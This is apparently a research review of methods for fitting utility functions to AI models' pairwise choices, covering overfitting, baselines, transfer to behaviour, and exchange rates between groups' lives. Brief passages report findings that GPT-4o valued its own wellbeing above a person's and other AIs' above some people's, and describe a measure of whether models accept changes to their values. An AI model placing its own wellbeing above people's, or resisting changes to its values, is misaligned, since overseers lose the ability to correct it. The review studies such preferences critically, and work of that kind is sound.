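When the data include every pair, overfitting adds only about four percentage points to the accuracy, even if the answers are pure noise. It adds less when the AI model has clear preferences, because small errors in the scores reverse the order of only the closest pairs. If GPT-5.1 answered all the pairs again, the accuracy would probably be only slightly below 92.79%. With two comparisons for each description instead of 71.5, an accuracy figure like this would be nearly useless.

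The formula also supports Mazeika and colleagues' report that their test pairs were kept out of the fit. For 500 outcomes and 8,965 pairs, it gives an accuracy of about 58% on the fitting data when the answers are coin flips. Their random answerer scored 50.3%, close to the 50% expected on pairs left out of the fit.

Asking about every pair does not protect against other errors. The 92.79% figure does not show whether the result would hold for a 145th description, and a utility model with several rankings could overfit the same answers more easily.

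### Baselines and probability scores

Autenrieth's figure should also be compared with a simple rule rather than with chance. The rule prefers descriptions that follow a principle to neutral ones, and neutral ones to those that contradict a principle. It predicts the choice in 6,912 of the 10,296 pairs and guesses at random in the other 3,384, where both descriptions are of the same type. If GPT-5.1's choices always followed this rule, the rule would be right 83.6% of the time, and the fitted utilities would be right in about 78% of the same-type pairs.

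That would still be well above chance, and the low rate of cycles is also evidence of finer preferences. Autenrieth reports that 99.78% of triads were transitive, so 0.22% formed cycles. An AI model that followed the rule and flipped ten coins for each remaining pair would produce cycles in about 1.1% of triads, even if ties never counted as cycles.

Three of the four lists in the study by Zhou and Ackerman have a similar shortcut. Each outcome on these lists saves some number of people of one religion or nationality, or of animals of one species. The AI models almost always preferred to save more of the same group. On the religion list, every model's three highest-ranked outcomes save 1,000 people each, and its three lowest-ranked save one each. A rule of saving the larger number would predict many of the choices on this list without any information about how the model ranks religions. Mean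 accuracy was 98.6% on the religion list and 92.1% on the list of policies, which has no such numbers. To test what the utilities add, researchers could report accuracy separately for pairs in which both outcomes save the same number.

Accuracy also ignores the sizes of the gaps between utilities. A probability score does not. One common choice is the log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the utility model gave to the answer the AI model actually chose. Lower is better. Suppose the AI model picks a horse over a kayak 70% of the time:

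| Predicted probability for the horse | Right about the majority? | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | no prediction | 0.69 |
| 70% | yes | 0.61 |
| 84% (gap twice too large) | yes | 0.68 |
| 93% (gap three times too large) | yes | 0.84 |

The last utility model has perfect accuracy on this pair, but its predicted probabilities are worse than always predicting 50%. Researchers who interpret only the ranking can report accuracy alongside a good baseline. If they also interpret the gaps between utilities, they need a probability score on held-out pairs and answers that vary. Zhou and Ackerman collected choices at temperature 0, where an AI model gives nearly the same answer each time. Their data can therefore support a ranking but contain little direct information about how often the AI model would choose the less preferred outcome.

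### Outcomes that the fit has never seen

A utility model with a separate score for each outcome cannot predict choices involving a bicycle until the AI model has compared a bicycle with something else. Only a utility model based on features, like the one for portfolios described earlier, can predict choices about new outcomes. Testing those predictions shows whether the features account for the AI model's choices.

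The test pairs should consist entirely of new outcomes. If researchers remove 20% of the outcomes from the fitting data and draw pairs at random from the full list, 64% of the pairs contain no new outcome, 32% contain one and 4% contain two. An average over all these pairs would mostly measure performance on familiar outcomes.

A subtler leak occurs when the fitting data contains near-copies of held-out sentences. Suppose researchers hold out "60 giant pandas are saved from dying" but fit the utility model to the same sentence with two pandas. A good prediction then shows that the utility model handles numbers well, but not that it can estimate the utility of saving a species absent from the fitting data. To test that, researchers would have to hold out every sentence about pandas and, with Autenrieth's descriptions, all three versions of a principle together.

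Wang and colleagues fitted a feature-based utility model to AI models' choices among 514 questions. AI models labelled each question on 15 dimensions, such as how helpful an answer could be and whether an honest answer would be unwelcome. The utility model assigned each label its own score on the Elo scale. Pooled across AI models, a high risk of an unwelcome truth lowered a question's score by 310 points, and obscenity lowered it by 463. If two questions differ only in the risk of an unwelcome truth, a 310-point gap means the AI models should pick the riskier one about 14% of the time. Other researchers could test that prediction on questions from another source.

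Such a check needs labels that do not depend on the choices. In the main analysis, Wang and colleagues used each AI model's own labels to explain its own choices. A model that tends to avoid a question for some other reason might also be more likely to label it uncomfortable, and the label would then predict the choice without causing it. Using labels from other AI models would reduce this risk. The models often disagreed about labels, and the feature scores changed noticeably when Wang and colleagues used consensus labels instead of each model's own.

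Sometimes researchers change an AI model's preferences and then test whether the change carries over to new choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose as a simulated citizen assembly would. Another AI model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the assembly by playing six citizens for each question, using profiles from US census data. On held-out questions, the trained model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

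The training and test questions used the same pool of 373 outcomes, and each outcome appeared in about 55 of the 10,196 training questions. The improvement therefore shows that the AI model learned to rank these outcomes more like the assembly did. Mazeika and colleagues also found less political bias on their separate list of policies, which is better evidence that the training changed the model's preferences over outcomes outside the pool. A direct test would be to give the assembly and the trained AI model pairs in which both outcomes were new. The AI model can answer such questions without any features or further fitting.

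### New wordings and new answer formats

To test whether utilities predict choices under a new wording, researchers fit them to answers under one prompt and predict the answers under another. The right baseline is the accuracy on a second run of the original prompt. If the utilities predict 92% of majority answers in that second run and 85% under the new wording, the wording accounts for the drop of seven percentage points. Fitting to several wordings and holding out another tests whether the utilities extend to wordings in general, if the researchers choose the wordings before seeing any results.

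A stronger test uses a different question format from the one used for fitting. Mazeika and colleagues asked AI models open questions, such as which painting from a museum in Boston they would save from a fire, and compared the replies with utilities fitted to forced choices. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in more than 60% of cases. Across models, the correlation between this share and the MMLU score was 0.87.

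A match between the AI model's reply to an open question and the option with the highest fitted utility is evidence of transfer, because the model wrote its reply without seeing two labelled options. The evidence is stronger with more options, since picking at random would match the top utility 20% of the time with five options and 5% of the time with twenty. Fame is a better baseline than chance, because an AI model that has read about one painting far more often than the others may name it in an open question and also favour it in every pair. Researchers could check how often the AI model names the most frequently mentioned option, and whether the utilities predict its replies any better than that. Both formats measure only what the AI model says it would do, because the choice to save a painting is hypothetical.

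The result for Llama 3.1 8B, the model trained to follow the citizen assembly, is harder to interpret. Its replies matched its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model still uses its utilities. But if training hardly changed its utilities for paintings and similar options, the open-ended questions could not show whether the new values affected its free-form replies.

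In Tim's forum post on trade-offs between values, *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, held-out accuracy for other AI models ranged from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for xAI's Grok-4, so a method that predicts one AI model well may do poorly on another. These figures come from 50 random splits, each using 90% of the data for fitting. The splits share most of their data, so their spread probably understates how much the accuracy would vary with a new set of questions.

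The post also uses Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another in simulated conversations, to make AI models trade off the same values in a new setting. The results agreed strongly with the scores' predictions for most of the models, though there were few comparisons.

### Offering a preferred outcome as a reward

If a person would rather save a thousand lives than one, we might expect them to work harder when a thousand lives depend on the work. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether AI models behave like this. They used the same seven models as in the forced-choice test, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities had predicted these models' forced choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%.

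The researchers asked these AI models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate Chinese passages into English. They told each model that its work was an entry in a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a particular intervention if the entry won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in the intervention, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other.

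Three other AI models judged each pair of entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised. They saw the entries in both orders and could declare a tie. There were 8,400 pairs of entries, and more than half ended in ties, which left 3,865 with a winner. The researchers ran further comparisons with the same judging procedure to check that the quality of the work could change at all:

| What the first prompt had | What the second prompt had | How often the first entry won, ties excluded | 95% interval |
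|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome | A less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6% |
| An instruction to make a great effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8% |
| "World-class" as a description of the AI model | "Skilled" as a description | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7% |
| A harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any of the 28 combinations of AI model and task, whereas the instruction to try harder improved the work in 25 of them. The upper end of the interval for the average effect of a preferred outcome is 3.6 points above an even split, about an eighth of the effect of the instruction. Counting ties as half a win for each side would lower the 51.2% to about 50.6%.

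The instruction to try harder made incident reports about 66 words longer and translations more fluent. But none of the measured features of the texts differed reliably between preferred and less preferred outcomes after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Zhou and Ackerman checked several simpler explanations for the missing effect:

- **The AI models were already doing their best.** The instruction to try harder improved their work, so they had room to improve. Preferred outcomes did no better than the ordinary prompt that the instruction easily beat.
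- **The AI models needed time to think about the reward.** Turning reasoning on for the essays made no difference.
- **The gaps in utility were too small.** Larger gaps did not lead to reliably more wins. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not improve the work compared with a prompt that mentioned no outcome.

The last check leaves some doubt. When Zhou and Ackerman sorted the pairs into ten bins by utility gap, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time in the bin with the largest gaps, more than in any other bin. With about 390 decided pairs in a bin, the standard error would be about 2.5 points if the judgements were independent. One high bin out of ten is weak evidence, and the overall trend was close to flat, but an effect should appear first in this bin. A follow-up could use only outcomes from the very top and bottom of each ranking, which the researchers avoided in the main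 test so that the result would not depend on a few extreme outcomes.

### Whether an AI model should work harder for a preferred outcome

The result rules out one prediction about fitted utilities, that AI models will do better work for a reward they prefer. How strong this is as evidence about the models' preferences depends on whether an agent with those preferences would have tried harder.

A simple decision model makes the assumptions explicit. An AI model that maximises expected utility should make an extra effort when

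(increase in the chance of winning) × (U(outcome) − U(no outcome)) > cost of the effort

Researchers can learn about the middle term from the fitted utilities only if the AI model has also compared the outcomes with no change. The other terms depend on the model's beliefs and its aversion to effort. The model may doubt that the sponsor exists, or that a better essay would change who wins. If it has almost no aversion to effort, a small benefit could justify full effort as well as a large one. But then any good outcome should have improved the work compared with no outcome, and the promise of 1,000 lives did not.

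The AI models did worse work when the outcome was harmful, which is evidence that they at least partly believed the outcome would follow. But developers train AI models to avoid helping with harmful projects, so a prompt that mentions one may lead to worse work whether or not the model believes that the money will follow. The effect of harmful outcomes therefore does not show that the models weighed up the consequences.

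An AI model could also care about the outcome but consider it irrelevant to how well it should write. A professional translator may have strong views about which charities deserve money and still translate every client's documents with the same care. Developers probably want AI models to behave this way, and training that rewards good work on every task would encourage it. The instruction to try harder and the forced-choice questions differ from the sponsor's promise because they are direct requests. All the results except the effect of harmful outcomes are consistent with an AI model that does what the prompt asks and treats the promise as background.

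Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the utilities do not act as incentives and that preferences which look misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion is well supported for these tasks and AI models, but the second depends on what kind of behaviour would cause harm. Deciding which patient to treat first is much closer to a forced choice than to an essay competition, and an AI agent's preferences could affect that decision even if they never affect how hard it works.

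Evidence from other behaviour supports this distinction. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI models act on their preferences in several settings. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found that the models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, but effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Donation advice, like the original questionnaire, involves choosing between options, so transfer to it is less surprising than transfer to the quality of an essay.

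### Choices that the AI model has to carry out

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, AI models carried out the tasks they chose, so their choices were closer to real behaviour than answers to a questionnaire alone. One experiment offered job assignments from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. The researchers cut off the models' replies to these assignments after 300 tokens to save money, but the models could not have known this when they chose.

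Another experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as alphabetizing 20 or 40 words. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. AI models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task than of a creative task with the same output length, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Matching output length is a good control because a general preference for shorter outputs would affect both kinds of task equally. An AI model might still choose shorter tedious tasks for a reason other than tedium, such as avoiding mistakes, since there are more ways to get 160 temperature conversions wrong than 160 metaphors.

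A third experiment compared AI models' choices with their free behaviour. The researchers let AI models write whatever they liked, then used an AI model to write 20 questions that would lead to similar texts. When they mixed these with 180 real questions from Quora, nearly every AI model preferred the new category to all nine categories of real questions. What AI models wrote when free to choose a subject therefore predicted what they picked in forced choices. However, an AI model wrote the new questions and people wrote the others, and the same study found that AI models prefer well-written questions. Rewriting the real questions in the style of the new ones would show how much of the effect comes from the subject.

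These experiments address a different question from Zhou and Ackerman's. The behaviour measured here is the choice of task, so the fitted scores directly describe which work an AI model takes on. The scores do not show that a model works harder on the tasks it prefers, or that its preferences among tasks extend to outcomes such as a fall in poverty. AI models also agreed more about categories of questions, where the typical rank correlation between two models was about 0.79, than about sectors of professional work, where it was 0.5 to 0.6.

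### How economic models transfer to new domains

Economists face the same problem when they fit a theory to one group of people or one kind of lottery and use it to predict another. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues compared how well economic theories of risk and flexible machine learning algorithms predict the guaranteed sum that people consider as good as a given lottery. The algorithms predicted better when they were fitted and tested on data from the same domain, but the economic theories predicted better on data from a new domain.

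Suppose, for example, that the fitting data contain only lotteries with prizes of up to $50, and people value a 50% chance of $50 at $21. An expected utility model with U(x) = x^0.8 fits this and predicts that they will value a 50% chance of $500 at $210. A random forest, a flexible algorithm that averages the answers to similar past questions, would predict about $21 again because its data include no larger prizes. The utility model may be wrong too, but its error is likely to be much smaller.

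Utility models for AI choices could show the same reversal. A mixture of several rankings might predict better than a single ranking in cross-validation over pairs, but worse when the prompt or the kind of outcome changes. Researchers who want to predict across domains should therefore compare utility models by holding out whole domains, for example by fitting feature weights to choices about gifts and policies and testing them on choices about tasks.

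Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues also show how to give a range for the error in the next domain. In a simplified version of their reasoning, researchers fit a utility function once, test it in 19 other domains and record the largest error. If those 19 domains and the next one are independent draws from the same source, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest error. The chance that the error in the next domain is larger than all the earlier ones is therefore at most 5%.

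The guarantee holds only if the domains are drawn independently from the same source. Researchers chose essay competitions, museum paintings and Quora questions because they were convenient to study, so success in 19 domains like these would give no such guarantee for an AI agent that manages a hospital's budget.

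## Reading exchange rates and other sizes off a fitted utility function

The most striking claims about what AI models value are about amounts. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A utility model can predict nearly every choice correctly and still get such a ratio wrong, because accuracy measures only whether it ranks the options correctly.

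Some statements about amounts need more than others:

| Statement about an AI model | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| It prefers a horse to a kayak | The answers determine the ranking |
| It values one horse as much as ten kayaks | The answers determine where one horse ranks among various numbers of kayaks |
| The gap from kayak to horse is twice the gap from mug to kayak | The answers determine the gaps, and the assumption that turns choices into gaps is correct |

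The second statement doesn't require cardinal utility. If one horse ranks above nine kayaks and below eleven, the exchange rate is about ten kayaks per horse, and changing the utility numbers without changing their order doesn't affect it. But researchers usually calculate the rate from fitted curves, so it also depends on the size of the gaps between utilities.

The gaps have the weaknesses described earlier, such as the lack of an upper limit when the answers are unanimous. They also depend on how researchers treat unusable answers. Zhou and Ackerman count each one as half a vote for each option. If an AI model picks the horse in 90% of its usable answers but a fifth of all its answers are unusable, the recorded share is 82%, and the Bradley–Terry gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52. An AI model that refuses more often when a question mentions certain groups would therefore seem to have weaker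 preferences about them.

### From a fitted curve to an exchange rate

In the exchange-rate experiments by Mazeika and colleagues, each outcome is a number N of units of some good, such as lives saved in one country. They first fit a separate utility to each outcome, then draw a curve through the utilities for each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of a single unit, and the slope a shows how strongly the AI model responds to the number of units, N. Each tenfold increase in N adds 2.3a to the utility.

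Let i stand for American lives and j for Japanese lives, and suppose both curves have the same slope. The AI model is indifferent when a ln N(i) + b(i) = a ln N(j) + b(j), which gives

N(i) / N(j) = exp((b(j) − b(i)) / a)

With an invented slope of 0.3 and a gap of 0.69 between the two values of b, the rate is exp(2.3), or 10. If the gap is off by up to 0.2 in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 19. At those limits, a Thurstonian model with variances of 1 predicts that the AI model picks one Japanese life over one American life 64% or 74% of the time. A difference of ten percentage points in the answers changes the rate almost fourfold.

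Doubling every utility doubles both the gap and the slope, so the rate stays the same. This makes exchange rates easier to compare between AI models than raw gaps are. But dividing by the slope magnifies small gaps when the slope is low. A gap of 0.69 gives a rate of 2 with a slope of 1, and about 1,000 with a slope of 0.1.

A high rate can therefore mean that the AI model strongly prefers one group or that it hardly responds to the number of lives. With a slope of 1, a rate of 10 implies that the model picks one Japanese life over one American life 95% of the time. With a slope of 0.1, it does so only 56% of the time, and it would choose to save 1,000 Americans over one American only 69% of the time. Researchers should report the slope next to the rate so readers can tell these cases apart.

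Zhou and Ackerman calculate a rank correlation for each group to check that fitted utilities rise with the number saved. This is a useful test for errors in the ranking, but a perfect rank correlation is compatible with an increasing curve of any slope or shape.

### Rates that change with the quantity

If the two slopes differ, no single exchange rate exists. The formula becomes

N(i) / N(j) = exp((b(j) − b(i)) / a(i)) × N(j)^(a(j)/a(i) − 1)

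Keep the American slope at 0.3 and the gap at 0.69. The number of American lives that equal each Japanese life is then:

| Japanese lives saved | Japanese slope 0.24 | Japanese slope 0.30 | Japanese slope 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 10 | 16 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 10 | 25 |

Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions and treat the resulting rates as reciprocal. With slopes of 0.30 and 0.36, one Japanese life equals 10 American lives in one direction, but in the other, one American life equals 0.147 Japanese lives, or 6.8 American lives per Japanese life. A combined figure does not show this disagreement. Mazeika and colleagues also express all rates relative to one good, such as Japanese lives, so an error in the utility of that good affects every rate in the chart.

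The logarithm is also only one of many possible curves. Suppose the data cover 1 to 100 American lives. The second and third curves below stay within 0.04 of the first over that whole range:

| Curve | American lives with a utility of 0.69 | American lives with a utility of 2.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ln N | 10 | 9,900 |
| 5.4 (N^0.05 − 1) | 11 | 3,900 |
| 6.7 (1 − N^−0.05) | 9 | 41,000 |

Within the range of the data, the choice of curve hardly matters. Beyond it, the rate comes mostly from the curve.

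Mazeika and colleagues exclude any good whose fitted curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. A curve just below this limit has a typical error of about 0.22 in utility, which at a slope of 0.3 corresponds to a factor of 2.1 in the number of lives. Averaging over points reduces independent errors but not errors from fitting the wrong shape of curve. The limit also doesn't exclude flat curves. If an AI model assigns nearly the same utility to saving one member of a group and saving a thousand, a logarithmic curve fits those utilities with very little error, but its near-zero slope produces enormous exchange rates. A limit on the relative uncertainty of the slope would exclude such curves.

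A critic who reran the experiments questioned fitting in two steps after finding fits that ranked $600,000 above $800,000. He suggested building the curve into the utility model from the start, which for eleven countries and ten quantities would replace 110 means with 22 curve parameters. The paper's first author replied that fitting the utilities separately lets researchers discover whether they follow a logarithm instead of assuming it. That is a good reason to do the separate fit first, but once researchers have checked that the curve fits, fitting it directly to the choices would make the rates less noisy.

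The shape can also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had AI models rate the outcomes of stock trades. When each rating came from a separate prompt, the ratings levelled off as gains or losses grew. When the AI model could see its own earlier ratings, the curves were straighter on average, though individual curves ranged from straight lines to nearly step-shaped. These are ratings rather than choices, but they show that diminishing sensitivity to amounts need not be fixed in an AI model.

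### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The claim about American and Japanese lives comes from questions about saving people from terminal illness. In the same way, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. In another experiment, they used years of healthy life and concluded that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. They call these biases morally concerning and note that the model's answers to direct questions may contradict them.

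In October 2025, a blogger used a similar method to publish rates for newer AI models. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, saving a white person was worth an eighth as much as saving a black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5's rates were almost equal across racial groups, except that white people were valued at about a twentieth as much as the others. Of the models tested, only xAI's Grok 4 Fast had roughly equal rates across both race and sex. Unequal rates therefore appear in models other than GPT-4o, but these results have the same weaknesses as the GPT-4o results because the methods are similar.

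In one of the blogger's comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other category of immigrant or citizen, and "illegal aliens" less than every category but one. The two labels largely describe the same people, so at least part of the gap must come from the wording. An exchange rate for "Americans" or "Christians" may likewise depend on how those words appear in the training data, and researchers could check this by describing each group in several ways.

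The blogger also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 values undocumented immigrants roughly 7,000 times as much as US immigration enforcement officers. If the questions went no higher than 1,000 people, no answer could show this rate directly, and the estimate would depend on the choice of curve as much as the numbers in the last column of the table above.

### News about lives or a choice between them

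Critics of the GPT-4o result objected that describing the model as trading lives suggests a decision, while the questions ask it to compare pieces of news. As in the earlier plague example, news that someone was cured also implies that they had been ill. One critic pointed out that the illness is more surprising where the disease is rare. An AI model could therefore prefer news of a Nigerian's recovery from malaria to news of an American's without valuing American lives any less.

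To test whether this matters, the critic rewrote the options so that each stated who would be saved and who would die. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities, though some preference remained. This is good evidence that the sizes depend on the prompt, but the reason is unclear. The new wording both makes the options mutually exclusive and mentions deaths, and either change could have reduced the gaps.

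The paper's first author replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world relative to a baseline, and that stating the deaths explicitly describes different states, so the utilities need not match. He also argued that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so mentioning it adds little information. In a check with the added phrase "who would otherwise die", the sizes had barely changed. But he agreed that an AI model has no single utility function, and said that letting the AI models reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

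The second objection was that an AI model forced to answer "A" or "B" may pick a letter without having any preference that would affect a real decision. The reply was that forced choices are standard in economics and that an indifferent model splits its answers evenly. This reply does not address a slight preference that disappears when the model can give another answer, as may have happened when Khan and colleagues offered GPT-4o a neutral option.

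Wording can also have large effects on answers to questions that aren't about lives. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording of the prompt raised the share of answers choosing option B from 4.3% to 68.8%, across 3,280 answers from several families of AI models.

The evidence therefore supports only the narrow claim that GPT-4o favours some nationalities over others when it compares short reports and answers immediately. To show that it would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, researchers would need to vary the nationalities in a task where its decision has that consequence, such as advising a charity on how to divide its budget.

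### Lotteries as a check on the scale

The lottery method described earlier gives sizes that do not depend on how random the answers are. Suppose researchers offer an AI model a choice between saving ten people for certain and a lottery that saves 100 people with probability p and one person otherwise. They vary p until the model picks each option half the time. A lower sampling temperature would make the switch sharper, but would not change the value of p at which it happens.

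If the logarithmic curve is the AI model's cardinal utility, the switch should come at a 50% chance of saving 100 people, because ln 10 is halfway between ln 1 and ln 100. The AI model would then be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and a lottery that saves 50.5 on average. An AI model that values every life equally would switch at 9%.

Ordinary comparisons may not distinguish between these two AI models. Suppose the second judges numbers imprecisely, with errors proportional to their size. It then confuses 10 with 100 as often as it confuses 1 with 10, so a utility model that assumes constant noise fits a logarithmic curve to its choices. Both AI models could have an exchange rate of 10 between lives in two countries, but only the first would consider going from ten lives to 100 no more valuable than going from one to ten.

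Using lotteries replaces the assumption about noise with the assumption that the model follows the expected utility rule, which may also fail. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) offered an AI decision model called Jev a choice between a certain outcome and a risky one with the same expected value. When the options were described as losses, Jev chose the risky one in 15 of 500 answers, all of them when that option came first. After an edit to the task, it chose the certain outcome every time. This could reflect a curved utility function or an attraction to certainty itself. The probabilities that Jev returned with its answers changed strongly between gains and losses even though its choices hardly did, so a scale built from those probabilities would depend on whether the options were described as gains or losses.

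*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) compares the risks AI models take when outcomes are described as gains and as losses, in civilian and military scenarios, and concludes that prospect theory emerges in language models. Under prospect theory, a chooser gives a stated probability of 50% a weight other than 50%, so the switching point no longer shows the utility directly.

Researchers can cancel out such a distortion by keeping the probabilities fixed and varying the prizes. Suppose a coin flip determines what happens, and the AI model is indifferent within each row of this table:

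| First option | Second option |
|---|---|
| Heads saves 10 people, tails gives a hospital nothing | Heads saves 1 person, tails gives the hospital $1,000 |
| Heads saves 100 people, tails gives a hospital nothing | Heads saves 10 people, tails gives the hospital $1,000 |

In both rows, the additional lives on heads make up for the same $1,000 on tails. The utility gap between one life and ten must therefore equal the gap between ten and 100, however much weight the AI model gives to heads. This inference holds only if the weights are the same in both rows and the value of the lives does not depend on the outcome on tails.

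Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable AI models come closer to the expected utility rule. This is evidence for treating the gaps between utilities as cardinal, because two different ways of measuring the gaps agree better in those models. How good the agreement is depends on how far apart the prizes' utilities are. An error of 0.2 in a lottery's utility is small if the prizes are 3 apart, but if they are 0.4 apart, it could put an evenly split lottery level with one of its prizes.

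They also found that the error tended to be smaller in models with higher MMLU scores when the uncertain events had no stated probabilities (correlation −0.68). For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates. This test also depends on how likely the AI model considers each candidate. If researchers could choose those probabilities freely, any utility between those of the best and worst candidates would fit. Tests with stated probabilities are therefore stronger. Running one on numbers of lives would show whether the logarithmic curve comes only from the noise assumption.

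### Delays and reversed preferences

Mazeika and colleagues also measured how AI models value delayed money. Each AI model chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later amount at which the AI model was indifferent between the two options. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential one fitted poorly. Across AI models, the hyperbolic fit improved with capability. The researchers left out AI models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

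Like the switching point of a lottery, the point of indifference does not depend on how random the answers are. But it measures how the AI model discounts dollars, which may differ from how the model discounts utility. If the model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $4,000 in three years, it values a dollar in three years at a quarter of a dollar now. If its utility of money is the square root of the amount, it values utility in three years at half of the same utility now.

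Their measure of whether AI models accept changes to their values depends more heavily on sizes. It uses descriptions of futures in which the AI model's preference between two outcomes has flipped, and counts a flip as more severe if the utility gap between the outcomes is larger. In larger AI models, more severe flips tended to have lower utility. This result depends on the cardinal scale being right, because a ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine which of two gaps is larger.

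### Asking for sizes in dollars

Researchers can also ask for amounts directly instead of inferring them from gaps in fitted utility. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers agree with each other. The models judged on behalf of a described user, such as someone who mainly wanted a low fare, so the results concern their estimates of another person's preferences rather than the models' own preferences.

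One type of question asked for the highest price the user would pay for an item. The other presented two items with listed prices and asked how much to add to the second price to make the user indifferent between the two offers. The test assumes that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, and places no other restriction on the values.

Suppose an AI model, asked the most a user would pay, answers $400 for a fast flight and $250 for a slow one. At prices of $360 and $220, the user would gain $40 from the fast flight and $30 from the slow one, so the fast flight could cost $10 more before the user became indifferent between the two. Now suppose the AI model is asked directly what change in the fast flight's price would make the user indifferent, and it answers that the price would have to fall by $50. The two types of question then give results that differ by $60 and favour different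 flights.

Ford and colleagues used 19 flights, 21 apartments and three hotel rooms, with three descriptions of the user in each domain. They asked each AI model 300 questions 15 times each, for a total of 4,500 answers. For every combination of domain and user description, they gave the items the dollar values that best fit the answers. They then simulated answers from a perfectly consistent set of values, with the observed amount of random variation, to see whether chance could explain the remaining errors.

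For five of the six AI models, it could not do so in any of the nine combinations, and for Qwen 3.6 27B it could not in four. The first three columns of figures show the typical remaining error as a share of the average price. The last two cover 48 comparisons per AI model between the two types of question:

| AI model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Types of question disagree | Types of question favour different offers |
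|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 65% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 88% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 42% | 2.1% |

The last two columns count only differences too large for sampling error to explain easily. Qwen's figures there are low probably because its answers varied more, which makes a disagreement harder to detect. Its remaining errors were as large as those of the others, so the low figures do not mean that its answers were more consistent.

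The errors for flights and apartments are small partly because those fits were more flexible. They had 19 free values for 38 flight questions and 21 for 39 apartment questions, while the hotel fits had only three for 23 questions. If the errors were random, this difference would make the hotel errors about 1.3 or 1.4 times as large as the others. They were at least four times as large, so most of the gap must have another cause. One possible cause is the range of hotel prices, from $100 to $1,000 a night. If an extra $100 matters more to the user at $1,000 than at $100, no fixed dollar values would fit the answers, even for a perfectly consistent user.

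The results therefore count against a utility function that subtracts the price dollar for dollar. They do not establish the abstract's broader conclusion, that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the judgements, because the test assumes that wealth and tight budgets have no effect. Such effects are a less convincing explanation for the flight results, where listed prices ranged from $220 to $520. Claude Opus 4.8 still favoured different flights under the two types of question in 5 of 18 comparisons.

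A further test used only questions about pairs. An AI model's answers for how much better B is than A and how much better C is than B should add up to its direct answer about A and C. Between 6% and 69% of these comparisons failed, depending on the AI model, but the failures rarely reversed a preference. The errors tended to grow when Ford and colleagues divided a change into more steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average error rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen, although this test covered only four changes. Rounding could produce this pattern, since rounding a $3 improvement up to $5 at each of sixteen steps adds $32 to the total.

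Ford and colleagues used one wording for each type of question and collected no answers from people, who also give inconsistent prices. They recommend that developers repeat the test on their own items and, where possible, compare the AI model's judgements with people's. They did not compare dollar answers with one-letter choices, so the study cannot show which method gives better sizes. It does show that the question still affects the answer when it asks for an amount directly.

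### How to report a size

For an exchange rate between two groups, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Report the slope of each curve, the range of quantities in the questions, and how often the AI model picks each group when the numbers are equal. List any goods left out because of a poor fit.
2. Resample the pairs, repeat the whole fit each time, and give an interval. In the example with a rate of 10, standard errors of 0.1 for the gap and 0.03 for the slope give a 95% interval from about 4.5 to 22, if the two errors are independent. If the interval for the slope includes zero, the rate has no finite upper limit.
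3. Refit with separate slopes and with other curves that match the data about equally well. Leave out rates that require quantities beyond those in the questions.
4. Repeat the study with options that state who dies as well as who is saved, with a neutral answer, with reasoning, and with other descriptions of the same groups. Give the rate for each version, because an average would hide the differences.
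5. If the gaps depend on a prior, a curve or an assumption about noise, report only what the ranking supports.

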